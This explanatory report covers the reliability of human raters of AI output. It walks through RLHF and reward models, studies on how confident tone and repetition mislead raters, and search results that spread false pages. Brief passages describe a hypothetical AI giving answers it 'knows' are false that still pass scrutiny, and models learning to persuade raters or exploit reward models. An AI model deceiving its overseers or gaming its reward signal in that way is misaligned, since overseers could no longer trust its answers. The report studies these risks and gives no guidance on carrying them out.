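# The reliability of human raters of AI output when misleading content is common

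## What does a human rater do, and when is a rating reliable?

A human rater is a person an AI developer pays or asks to judge what an AI system has written. Raters compare answers, score them or check their facts. Research papers also call raters annotators or labelers. Developers use the judgements to test and train language models (systems that produce text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), so one rater's mistake can affect far more than the answer being rated.

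To tell a true answer from a false one, a rater has to rely on memory, a web search or perhaps an AI tool. All of these, and the answer itself, can contain false and AI-generated material. Careful raters may then make the same mistake, and a model trained on their judgements may learn it. How serious the problem is depends on what happens to a rating afterwards and on what it means for a rating to be reliable.

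### From one question to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. One person asked two models who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered only "Jacob Zuma." GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the latest sources were worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, since Zuma had left office in 2018.

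The training data include the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. The data are therefore the same whether the rater knew who governed South Africa or simply liked the longer, more courteous reply.

Developers use such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a second model, trained to imitate human ratings, scores highly. The developer usually starts by fine-tuning the first model on example answers that people wrote. Raters then compare that model's answers, because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. If several raters judge the same item, the developer combines their verdicts, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as a separate step.

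Next the developer trains a reward model, which predicts which output a rater would prefer. This is often a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that gives a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A and B are two answers to the same question, and r_A and r_B are the numbers, called rewards, that the reward model assigns to them. P is the predicted probability that a rater picks A, and exp means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The formula turns a difference in rewards of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. If r_A is higher by 1, the formula gives 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Conversely, if 80% of raters pick A, the matching difference is about 1.4. Training adjusts the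 reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A reward therefore has no fixed zero point and no threshold above which an answer counts as true. When both answers are false, the one that raters dislike less still gets the higher reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure. The score reflects whatever raters based their choices on, whether that was their knowledge of the subject or the courtesy of the answer.

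In the last step, the model answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because otherwise the training may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. No rater needs to read these answers. The choice about South Africa now makes the model slightly more likely, across many questions, to give answers with whatever set GPT-4's answer apart from the two-word one. A common variant, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the choices themselves. Developers rarely stop after one round. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which preference data and reward models keep changing.

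### Kinds of rating, and what people still rate in 2026

In a pairwise preference, the rater chooses between two answers. This is quick, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that it may hide how strong the preference was. A rater who finds A slightly easier to read and a rater who knows that B is false would both record a preference for A. For a factuality label, the rater marks an answer or a single claim as true, false or impossible to settle. For a rubric score, the rater checks the answer against a list of criteria. For the South African question, these might be that the answer names the current president and admits that its information could be out of date.

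Some answers need no rater because a program can check them, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. Training can use the outcome directly as a verifiable reward. Where no such check exists, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A second language model can make these judgements far more cheaply than people can.

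Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that one human-labelled example costs about $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 project. A synthetic example, for which AI models write the answers and choose between them, cost one to two cents. They trained three open models on each kind of data, with equal budgets. Up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data every time. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models on general helpfulness, and for none on summarization. An AI judge scored all the results on helpfulness and summarization, so they are weak evidence on whether either kind of label gets facts right. To check the judge, two of the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task by hand.

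Large developers also still use human raters. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last of which means trying to provoke bad behaviour. Panels that included domain experts also used standardized rubrics to score how far the model could help somebody make biological or chemical weapons. Google's July summary of Gemini's training data (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data, which shows that human preferences are still used but not how much. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data that OpenAI and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals, and synthetic data from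 OpenAI's own models, but does not mention ratings.

Ordinary users also rate AI output. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, customers can tune a model on their own preference pairs to capture tastes that are hard to define with specific labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) finds that safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming exercises also rely on human feedback. A wrong human judgement can therefore distort the testing of a model as well as its training.

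### Accuracy and agreement

A rating is judged right or wrong by comparing it with a gold label, a reference judgement based on more time, expertise or evidence than the rater had. Rater accuracy is the share of ratings that match the gold labels. The reliability of gold labels depends on their source. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses verdicts from strong AI models because having people judge every response was impractical, and acknowledges that this doesn't rule out biases the AI judges share.

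Rejecting a true answer lowers a rater's accuracy as much as accepting a false one. When misleading content is the concern, accepting a false answer is the worse mistake. The false positive rate measures how often this happens, as the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. For example, if 90 of 100 answers are true and a rater marks all 100 as correct, the rater's accuracy is 90%, but the false positive rate is 100% because the rater accepted all 10 false answers.

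Agreement is the share of items on which raters give the same judgement, whether or not it is right. It is easy to compute because it needs no gold label, and people may be tempted to treat it as a sign of quality. When two of the researchers in Banerjee and colleagues' study labelled the same comparisons, they agreed on 80% for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree on about half. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.21 for summaries. With 50 items per task these figures are rough, but they are not unusually low; the paper cites 63% raw agreement for a well-known Anthropic dataset on helpfulness. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a review of major RLHF papers found no agreement statistics in most of their methodology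 sections.

Low agreement among raters doesn't necessarily mean error, because on matters of taste people may just want different things. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for keeping such variation in the data. Factual questions leave less room for this kind of disagreement, but they carry a greater risk of mistaking high agreement for accuracy.

Suppose five raters judge the South African question, and each looks up the name on the same outdated page, which still lists Zuma as president. All five choose the two-word answer, so they agree completely but are all wrong. Adding more raters who rely on that page would not make the result more accurate.

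Systematic errors are mistakes that many raters make in the same direction, so they do not cancel when a developer combines ratings. Random errors, such as those caused by haste or a misclick, differ from rater to rater and tend to cancel. If five raters each have an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

Quality control often aims to catch random error. Cai and Li model a user's attentiveness as a number from 0, where the user chooses at random, to 1, where the user's choices follow the preferences of the whole human population. Filtering out users who choose at random is a sensible way to deal with inattention. But if most of the population believes something false, a perfectly attentive user in this model will usually pick the false answer.

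*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which analyses PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, provides evidence that inconsistent real raters lean in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points. If those raters had only been noisy, removing them should have left the average roughly unchanged. But a gold label is much harder to get for harm than for a president's name, so these figures don't show which group was right.

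### How misleading content reaches a rating

Misleading content can affect a rating through the answer itself, the pages the rater consults, the rater's prior beliefs, or the AI tools the rater uses.

A false answer may be fluent, detailed and confident. Pairwise comparison, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses, which gives a confident falsehood an advantage over a hedged truth. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) illustrate a more troubling risk with a hypothetical AI system whose confident answers stand up to human scrutiny even though the system "knows", in a very broad sense, that they are incorrect. They also expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the system's abilities and the overseer's widens.

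A rater who distrusts an answer will look it up, and may find pages that are outdated, wrong or written by a language model. Pages that agree may all rely on one source. Prior beliefs affect whether the rater looks anything up at all. For example, a rater who remembers President Zuma from the news may see no need to check an answer that calls him president. A rater may also ask a chatbot, or the rating interface may display an AI's verdict beside the answer. If that AI learned from the same material as the model being rated, both may make the same error, and their agreement will look like confirmation to the rater.

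A rating task is a contaminated item when the sources or beliefs that raters rely on favour the false answer. The term describes the task and doesn't imply that the rater is at fault. Even a conscientious rater can do worse on such an item than someone who guesses at random.

### An invented set of 1,000 comparisons

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A developer collects 1,000 comparisons, each with a gold label that the developer has not yet seen. A single rater picks the right answer in 80% of the 900 ordinary comparisons and 35% of the 100 contaminated ones. The last column gives the expected accuracy of a majority vote among five such raters whose mistakes are independent.

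| Items | Comparisons | Right | Wrong | Accuracy, one rater | Accuracy, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 720 | 180 | 80% | 94.2% |
| Contaminated | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35% | 23.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 755 | 245 | 75.5% | 87.1% |

With one rater, most of the labels on contaminated items are wrong. These items make up a tenth of the set but account for more than a quarter of the errors. Overall accuracy is still 75.5%, only 4.5 points below the accuracy on ordinary items, so a developer who saw only the overall figure could reasonably conclude that the raters were a little careless.

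Hiring four more raters per item raises overall accuracy to about 87%, but lowers accuracy on the contaminated items to below 24%, because a majority vote amplifies whichever way the raters already lean. Spot checks do not help much either. If the developer obtains gold labels for 50 comparisons chosen at random, about five will be contaminated, and raters will have misjudged about three of those. They will also have made about nine errors on ordinary items, and the developer cannot tell the two kinds of error apart unless it already suspects which questions are contaminated.

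## How well do people judge the truth of AI-written text without help?

In Google DeepMind's study of AI fact-checking aids, raters working without help were 75.1% accurate, close to the 80% in the invented example. An average like this doesn't show which errors raters miss. They miss more errors when an answer sounds confident, and they tend to accept a text that is mostly true.

### Confident wording hides errors from raters

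Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of AI outputs and counted the errors that raters found. Five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. For some outputs, a hidden instruction told the model to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and for others to respond authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Paid crowdworkers recruited through the website Prolific marked the outputs for factual errors and six other faults. The researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude refusals.

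| Tone of the answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers marked errors twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers marked them less than a third as often. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found only about one in eleven of the errors in assertive answers, compared with more than half in cautious ones. These ratios are rough because the 300 checked outputs covered five writing styles, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 60 outputs. The researchers also acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

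Inattention doesn't explain the result well. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different question as decoys, and the crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. The researchers asked them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, so the study did not test reading alone. But the crowdworkers had little time for checking. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so they probably spent about three minutes or less checking two answers for seven kinds of fault.

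Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in the decoys, although an answer to the wrong question can be accurate. Their general impression that an answer was bad had apparently affected how they judged its facts. When a separate group of crowdworkers scored only the overall quality of the outputs, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal did. Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68, so a model trained on such scores may learn to convince raters without becoming more accurate.

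The study tested paid raters on the sort of task developers give them, so it is some of the most relevant evidence available. The effect probably still runs in the same direction in 2026, but its size may be different because the models in the study were much weaker than current ones and made different mistakes.

Trusting a confident tone can mislead raters because models often sound confident when they are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge (an expression of doubt). A rater who treated every hedge as a warning would have flagged about a quarter of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

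People who use these systems often rely on similar cues. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of users, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up. Of these, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. But people can only describe the hallucinations they noticed, and a well-written one would not show that sign. Confidence is not much help either, since participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), who judged the logic of online comments, were about equally confident whether or not a comment contained a fallacy. They also found some fallacies harder to notice than others, rating hasty generalizations and false dilemmas as more logical than slippery-slope arguments.

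### One false sentence among several true ones

A rater may accept a false date because they don't know the right one, but errors on a task that supplies all the evidence must have another cause. When judging a summary, the rater has the source document and only needs to check whether it supports the summary. Under the benchmarks for this task, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence, so one unsupported sentence should be enough to fail it.

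Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human annotators follow the strict rule that one bad sentence makes the whole summary fail. Most benchmarks record only one human verdict per summary, so the researchers had five AI models judge each sentence separately. They then combined the sentence verdicts using either the strict rule, which gives a summary with one bad sentence out of three a score of 0, or averaging, which gives it 0.67. If annotators apply the strict rule, their verdicts should track the strict score more closely than the average.

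On two of four benchmarks, human verdicts correlated more closely with the average than with the strict score for all five AI judges. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, with 20,000 summaries, the correlation for the strongest judge was 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the strict score. The evidence was weaker on the other two benchmarks, where the average correlated better for three of the five judges.

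The AI judges could be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries that humans had passed but all five judges had objected to. These made up between 2% and 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked a sample against the source documents and confirmed that 61 of 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. Some of the averaging may come from the benchmarks, which used different annotation schemes and converted the results into a single yes or no, but this explains the confirmed errors less well.

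This finding applies to paid raters more directly than most, because it concerns labels that researchers already use to test and train models. It also matters for longer answers, because a rater who judges by overall impression will probably approve an answer in which one sentence in ten is false.

Participants in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) read explanations of what an AI agent was doing, some of which contained hallucinations. The experiment was probably too small to show whether participants could detect them. It found no significant link between the hallucinations present and those participants perceived, but the reported margin of error is compatible with anything from a negative link to a strong positive one. The paper's conclusion that participants could not detect hallucinations is therefore too strong.

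### Telling that a text is AI-written and telling that it is false

Studies of the general public often test whether people can recognize AI-written text. People can have this skill without being able to recognize false statements, and vice versa.

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people recruited through Facebook advertisements to judge whether tweets were accurate and whether a person or an AI wrote them. Each participant saw one tweet on each of 11 topics, including vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth. The tweets came from a set of 220, half written by Twitter users and half by GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020. Half of each group was false. Two of the researchers had first judged each tweet's accuracy independently, and they kept only tweets on which they agreed.

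Participants correctly identified 91% of the false tweets and 78% of the true ones. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a tweet, they were right half the time, no better than guessing. They tended to answer "a person", so they did better on tweets that people had written.

In the most recent experiment, *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 504 people rate short news texts, rather than tweets, on separate sliders for origin and truth, giving 2,438 judgements. The AI-written texts came from seven models. The best of these was GPT-4o, which is well behind current systems. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

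| Texts | Truth, true items | Truth, false items | Origin, true items | Origin, false items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by people (Spitale and colleagues) | 72% | 92% | 67% | 60% |
| Tweets by GPT-3 (Spitale and colleagues) | 84% | 89% | 34% | 40% |
| News by AI models (Loth and colleagues) | 65.8% | 75.1% | 44.6% | 58.6% |

Spitale and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 both informs and misinforms better than people do, but the first effect was much larger. Participants recognized GPT-3's true tweets as true 12 percentage points more often than they did true tweets by people. GPT-3's false tweets fooled them 11% of the time, against 8% for false tweets by people, a difference the researchers call small. Overall, participants judged the truth of GPT-3's tweets more accurately, even though they usually mistook them for human ones.

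The ability to recognize AI text is almost useless for rating AI output, because raters already know that a model wrote the answer. It could help with the web pages they consult, but whether a person or a model wrote a page doesn't determine whether it is accurate. Training also seems to improve this skill only slightly. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) cites earlier work in which untrained readers identified GPT-3's text at chance level and trained readers reached 55%.

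The truth scores are only suggestive evidence of how well raters would do. Participants in the Twitter study judged well-known myths, such as the supposed links between vaccines and autism or between 5G and COVID-19, and many would have known the answer before they read the tweet. A rater checking the date of a minor treaty doesn't have that advantage, so the 91% score probably overstates how well people spot falsehoods in ordinary AI answers. The lower scores for news may be closer to how well raters would do, but those participants weren't paid raters either, and a news text provides different clues from a chatbot's answer.

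### Why repeated claims feel truer

Relying on memory can mislead people because they also remember false claims. People tend to judge a statement truer because they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino described it in 1977, after having students rate the truth of plausible trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements repeated each time, whether true or false, but not for new ones. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

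In 2010 Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled the existing experiments and estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth ratings by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations on average. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical repeated statement would rank above roughly two-thirds of new ones. This moderate effect would rarely make a rater accept an obvious absurdity, but it could decide the rating when the rater was unsure. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found in 2018 that a single earlier exposure made invented news headlines seem more accurate, and that the effect was still present a week later.

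Knowledge only partly protects people from believing false statements. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed in 2015 that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew. For example, participants who could correctly name the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots in a separate test still rated the statement that it is called a sari as truer after reading it twice. Knowledge did lower their belief in false statements overall.

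A 2020 study by Nadia Brashier and colleagues found that when participants judged the accuracy of each statement on first reading, later repetition no longer increased their belief in falsehoods that contradicted their knowledge. Repetition still increased belief when participants lacked the relevant knowledge. Because raters routinely judge accuracy, they may have some protection from this effect on subjects they know.

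All of these experiments used ordinary participants and short statements, so they are only indirect evidence about paid raters. But a rater may see the same falsehood in the news, on several web pages and in both of the answers being compared, and may read it a dozen times when judging many answers to one question.

### Suspicion and the rejection of true statements

A rater who has learned to distrust AI output may reject true statements. General suspicion leads raters to accept fewer false statements, but it does not make them better at telling true from false.

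The table above fits this pattern. Spitale and colleagues' participants rejected 22% of true tweets but accepted only 9% of false ones. For AI-written news, the corresponding figures were 34.2% and 24.9%. Besides suspicion, unclear writing may have contributed. The true tweets by people came from random Twitter users, some of whom may have expressed themselves badly, and participants rejected these more often than GPT-3's true tweets. The setting probably contributed too, since a quiz about disinformation leads people to expect it.

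Reporting accuracy on true and false items separately matters because a combined figure depends on the share of items that are true. Suppose that people with the Twitter study's error rates judge 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true. They accept 702 of the true statements and reject 91 of the 100 false ones, so their accuracy is 79.3%. If 900 of the statements are false instead, the same people reach 89.7% without being any better at the task. In the first case, 198 of the 289 statements they reject are true, so a developer who removed everything they rejected would discard about two true statements for each false one.

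Loth and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about fake news were somewhat more suspicious that a text came from a machine (a correlation of 0.20), but hardly any more accurate (below 0.12). Those who took longer than the median of 34 seconds judged truth more accurately (74.1% against 67.3%). The researchers call this comparison exploratory because it doesn't account for repeated judgements by the same person.

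*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier report from the same project, found instead that familiarity with fake news correlated with better judgements of truth, with a coefficient of 0.29. The two papers are not independent, because they draw on the same survey platform and archived dataset, and neither explains the difference. The earlier paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants who each rated at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000. Its findings on suspicion are best treated as hypotheses.

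Participants fall into two groups, "Skeptics", who distrust nearly everything, and "Believers", who trust nearly everything. After about 30 texts, people also increasingly answer "fake". If raters behave the same way, the two groups' mistakes would partly cancel out in a mixed team, but the drift towards "fake" would be a systematic error. Neither pattern would be visible in an overall accuracy score.

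### What makes a false text laborious to check

A rater who neither trusts a confident tone nor rejects everything still has to decide what to check and for how long, and some false texts make this much harder than others. For *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven recent language models write 5,880 misleading articles on 60 news topics. Some articles were entirely invented, and others distorted real ones. An AI judge, GPT-5.2, scored each article from 1 to 5 on qualities that matter to fact-checkers, such as how credible its sources seem and how much work it would take to check. On the scale for work, a 1 means that a reader could debunk the article within a minute, and a 5 means that it contains several claims that only an expert could settle, if anyone could.

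The invented articles often combined invented people with real institutions, including the US Federal Reserve, which recurred. For example, an article might quote a made-up Federal Reserve economist on a rise in loan defaults. A rater can confirm in seconds that the Federal Reserve exists, and may find that defaults are a real concern. It is much harder to show that the economist does not exist, or never said this, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence. Articles that the judge scored as more work to check also tended to contain more claims for which a separate AI fact-checking agent could not find enough evidence either way.

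The distorted articles were also difficult because they kept most of the originals' references and many of their facts. The fact-checking agent found support for 25% to 83% of their claims, depending on how the researchers had produced the text, compared with 10% to 53% in the invented articles. The distorted articles generally seemed more credible and less work to check, so a reader would have less reason to compare them with the originals. Zhang and colleagues' annotators also tended to pass this kind of text, in which a false statement appears among many true ones.

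Writing an article cost 1.45 US cents on average, while having the agent check it cost 17.86 cents, about twelve times as much. For the cheapest model, checking cost 169 times as much as writing. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost.

These prices are for an AI agent, and a human fact-checker would cost far more. The effort scores estimate how laborious an article looks rather than measuring how long anyone took. Two people scored a sample of 100 articles from the text alone, and the AI judge agreed with them reasonably well. This supports using the scores as a measure of first impressions, which a rater must rely on when deciding whether to look something up.

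## Does looking things up still help when search results contain false pages?

A rater who doubts an answer can look it up, and Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to do this on Google or Wikipedia. Whether this helps depends on what the search returns. In experiments with members of the public, searching made people more willing to believe true news, but often false news as well. When researchers filled a results page mostly with wrong information, people did worse than without searching.

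### Five experiments on checking the news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, 2023). They chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, mostly within three days of publication. Participants rated the central claim of each article as true or as false or misleading, or said they could not tell. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the gold label.

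In the first and fifth studies, the researchers asked one group to search online before answering and did not ask the other. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after the researchers asked them to search. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of "true" verdicts. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Study | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
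|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1* |
| 3 | As in study 2, three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | As in study 2, COVID-19 articles only | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5 | Separate groups, search compulsory | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first study, belief in false articles rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of participants who had correctly called an article false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false.

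Searching can still do more good than harm if most of what people check is true. If searching has the effects found in the first study, people who look up 1,000 articles, 900 of them true, would accept about 65 more true articles and 6 more false ones than if they hadn't searched. If it has the effects found in the second study and half the articles are false, they would accept about 11 more true articles and 35 more false ones. Searching is therefore riskiest when the answers being checked are likely to be false.

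The quality of search results seems to explain part of the effect. In the fifth study, researchers used a browser extension to record the first ten Google results that participants saw, then looked up each site's score from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Among participants whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, belief in false articles was clearly higher than in the group that did not have to search. Among those who saw only very reliable sites, it was about the same as in that group, so good results apparently prevented the harm but did not help people reject false articles. This comparison can't prove that the results caused the beliefs, because people who type better queries may also judge articles better.

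### Criticism and later evidence

The gold labels in these experiments are uncertain. Agreement among the fact-checkers was only 0.42 on a version of kappa for several raters, which the researchers call quite low. When the researchers kept only the false articles that would still be labeled false if one fact-checker changed their verdict, searching still increased belief, but the effect was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants might also have changed their verdicts on a second look without searching. The two studies that used separate groups avoid this problem and found an effect in the same direction.

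Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues argue in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) that how people search matters more than whether they search. They reanalysed 765 queries about misleading articles from the fifth study. Participants who recognized an article as false had made more queries (1.8 on average, against 1.5), and their results came from sites with higher NewsGuard scores (87 against 83 out of 100). Both differences are small, and NewsGuard had scored only about 30% of the pages. The analysis covers only people who searched, so it cannot show that searching itself is harmless.

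Elsweiler and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 200 people searched for information on a recent article that fact-checkers had found misleading. About 59% identified it as fake and 31% believed it. Everyone searched, so this is not a replication, because there was no group that didn't search to compare them with. Some participants saw a tip above the results, such as to use their own words in the query, but the tips did not significantly improve the quality of the search results. In the group advised to read the whole results page before writing a query, 77.8% identified the article as fake, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. This difference is promising but tentative, because each group had only about 40 people and the difference was not tested statistically.

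Searching did help, however, in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), where 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after an internet search. Their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These participants seem to have doubted the videos from the start, and plenty of reliable pages about COVID-19 existed. Searching may work well under those conditions and still fail on an obscure claim that sounds plausible.

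None of these participants were raters of AI output. Raters may be more practised at checking claims, but also more hurried. The studies show that telling people to search doesn't reliably protect them from false claims, but not how often searching would mislead a rater.

### How a search goes wrong

Searches that copy an article's headline or web address seem more likely to return unreliable news. In Aslett and colleagues' fifth study, about 9% of queries did this, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable news site among the first ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Such queries naturally find the article itself, but when it was excluded from the results, the figures were still 57% and 18%.

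One of the articles claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Reliable news sites write about famines, but they are unlikely to call one engineered. Of the participants' queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". A rater who pastes a distinctive phrase from an AI answer into a search engine takes the same risk. Some low-quality publishers repeat an unusual phrase across their stories and encourage readers to search for it.

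A query misleads raters most when few reliable pages match it. If only unreliable sites use a phrase or cover a topic, those sites appear first in the search results. Researchers call this lack of reliable pages a data void. Searches for false claims often run into data voids because reputable publishers rarely write about things that never happened. A rater who searches for an invented economist, for example, may find only the original false article and a few sites that repeated it.

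Breaking news creates a temporary data void. Fact-checkers often take days or weeks to publish, and they never examine most false stories. Waiting a few months may not help, since Aslett and colleagues found almost the same effect three to six months after publication as in the first two days. Elsweiler and colleagues searched for information about the fifth study's articles more than two years after they appeared. The results came from much more reputable sites, with average scores of about 95. The researchers suggest that publishers had removed some false articles and that search engines had demoted others. But their searches used Bing instead of Google and queries written by a language model, so time may not explain the whole improvement.

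The order of the results can also mislead. In the same simulation, average reliability tended to rise from the first result to the tenth, although people mostly click on the first few. Reading further down the results would help a rater in that case, but much less if all ten pages repeat the same story.

### Three sources, or one source three times

Low-quality news sites often reuse each other's stories, so a false claim can appear on several sites that seem to confirm one another.

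An AI answer says that two countries signed a minor treaty in 1987. The rater suspects a mistake and puts the chance that 1987 is right at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Assume that a web page about the treaty gives 1987 with a probability of 60% if that is the right year and 20% if it isn't. The other pages give a different year or none. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, tells the rater to multiply the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

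new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.2) = 1/4 × 3 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 correspond to a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The first page has made 1987 more believable, but that answer is still more likely to be wrong than right.

Now the rater finds two more pages that say 1987. If the three writers worked independently, so that an error by one doesn't make an error by another more likely, each page multiplies the odds by 3. The odds become 1/4 × 27, or 6.75 to 1, a probability of 87%. If the two later pages copied the first, they would say 1987 whether or not it was true, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 43%.

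In an intermediate case, each later page might have a 50% chance of being a copy and otherwise rest on its own research. It would then have an 80% chance of giving 1987 if that year is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and a 60% chance if it is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Each later page that gives 1987 would therefore multiply the odds that the year is right by only 4/3.

| What the rater finds | Odds multiplied by | Probability that 1987 is right |
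|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 20% |
| One page | 3 | 43% |
| One page and two copies of it | 3 | 43% |
| One page and two that may be copies | 5.3 | 57% |
| Three independent pages | 27 | 87% |

A rater who mistakes the copies for independent sources will approve the answer with 87% confidence, even though the evidence points slightly against it. After ten pages, the rater's confidence will exceed 99.9%, while the correct probability will still be 43%.

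Identical sentences used to be a useful sign of copying, but a language model can easily reword a page to remove them. Two pages may also share an error because the same model wrote both, even if neither copied the other. The rater therefore has to find out where each page got the date, which takes far longer than counting pages.

### How much of the web is AI-written, and how much is false?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of AI-written web pages. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages dated January 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran AI-text detection software on the pages and corrected for its estimated errors, partly by checking how often it flagged pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. They estimated that by August 2026, a language model had written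 or edited text on about 24% of pages. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Well-connected sites contained less of it. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred sites most central to the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central sites, mostly those of small businesses, local organizations and individuals. Raters are more likely to reach the least central sites when they search for an obscure topic.

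These figures describe who wrote the text, not whether it is true, since a dog-walking service may use a chatbot to polish an accurate price list. Measuring how common false pages are would require checking the claims on a large sample of pages, and nobody seems to have done this for the web as a whole. The closest figure from Aslett and colleagues dates from 2021 and covers sites rather than individual claims. In their fifth study, 38% of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one.

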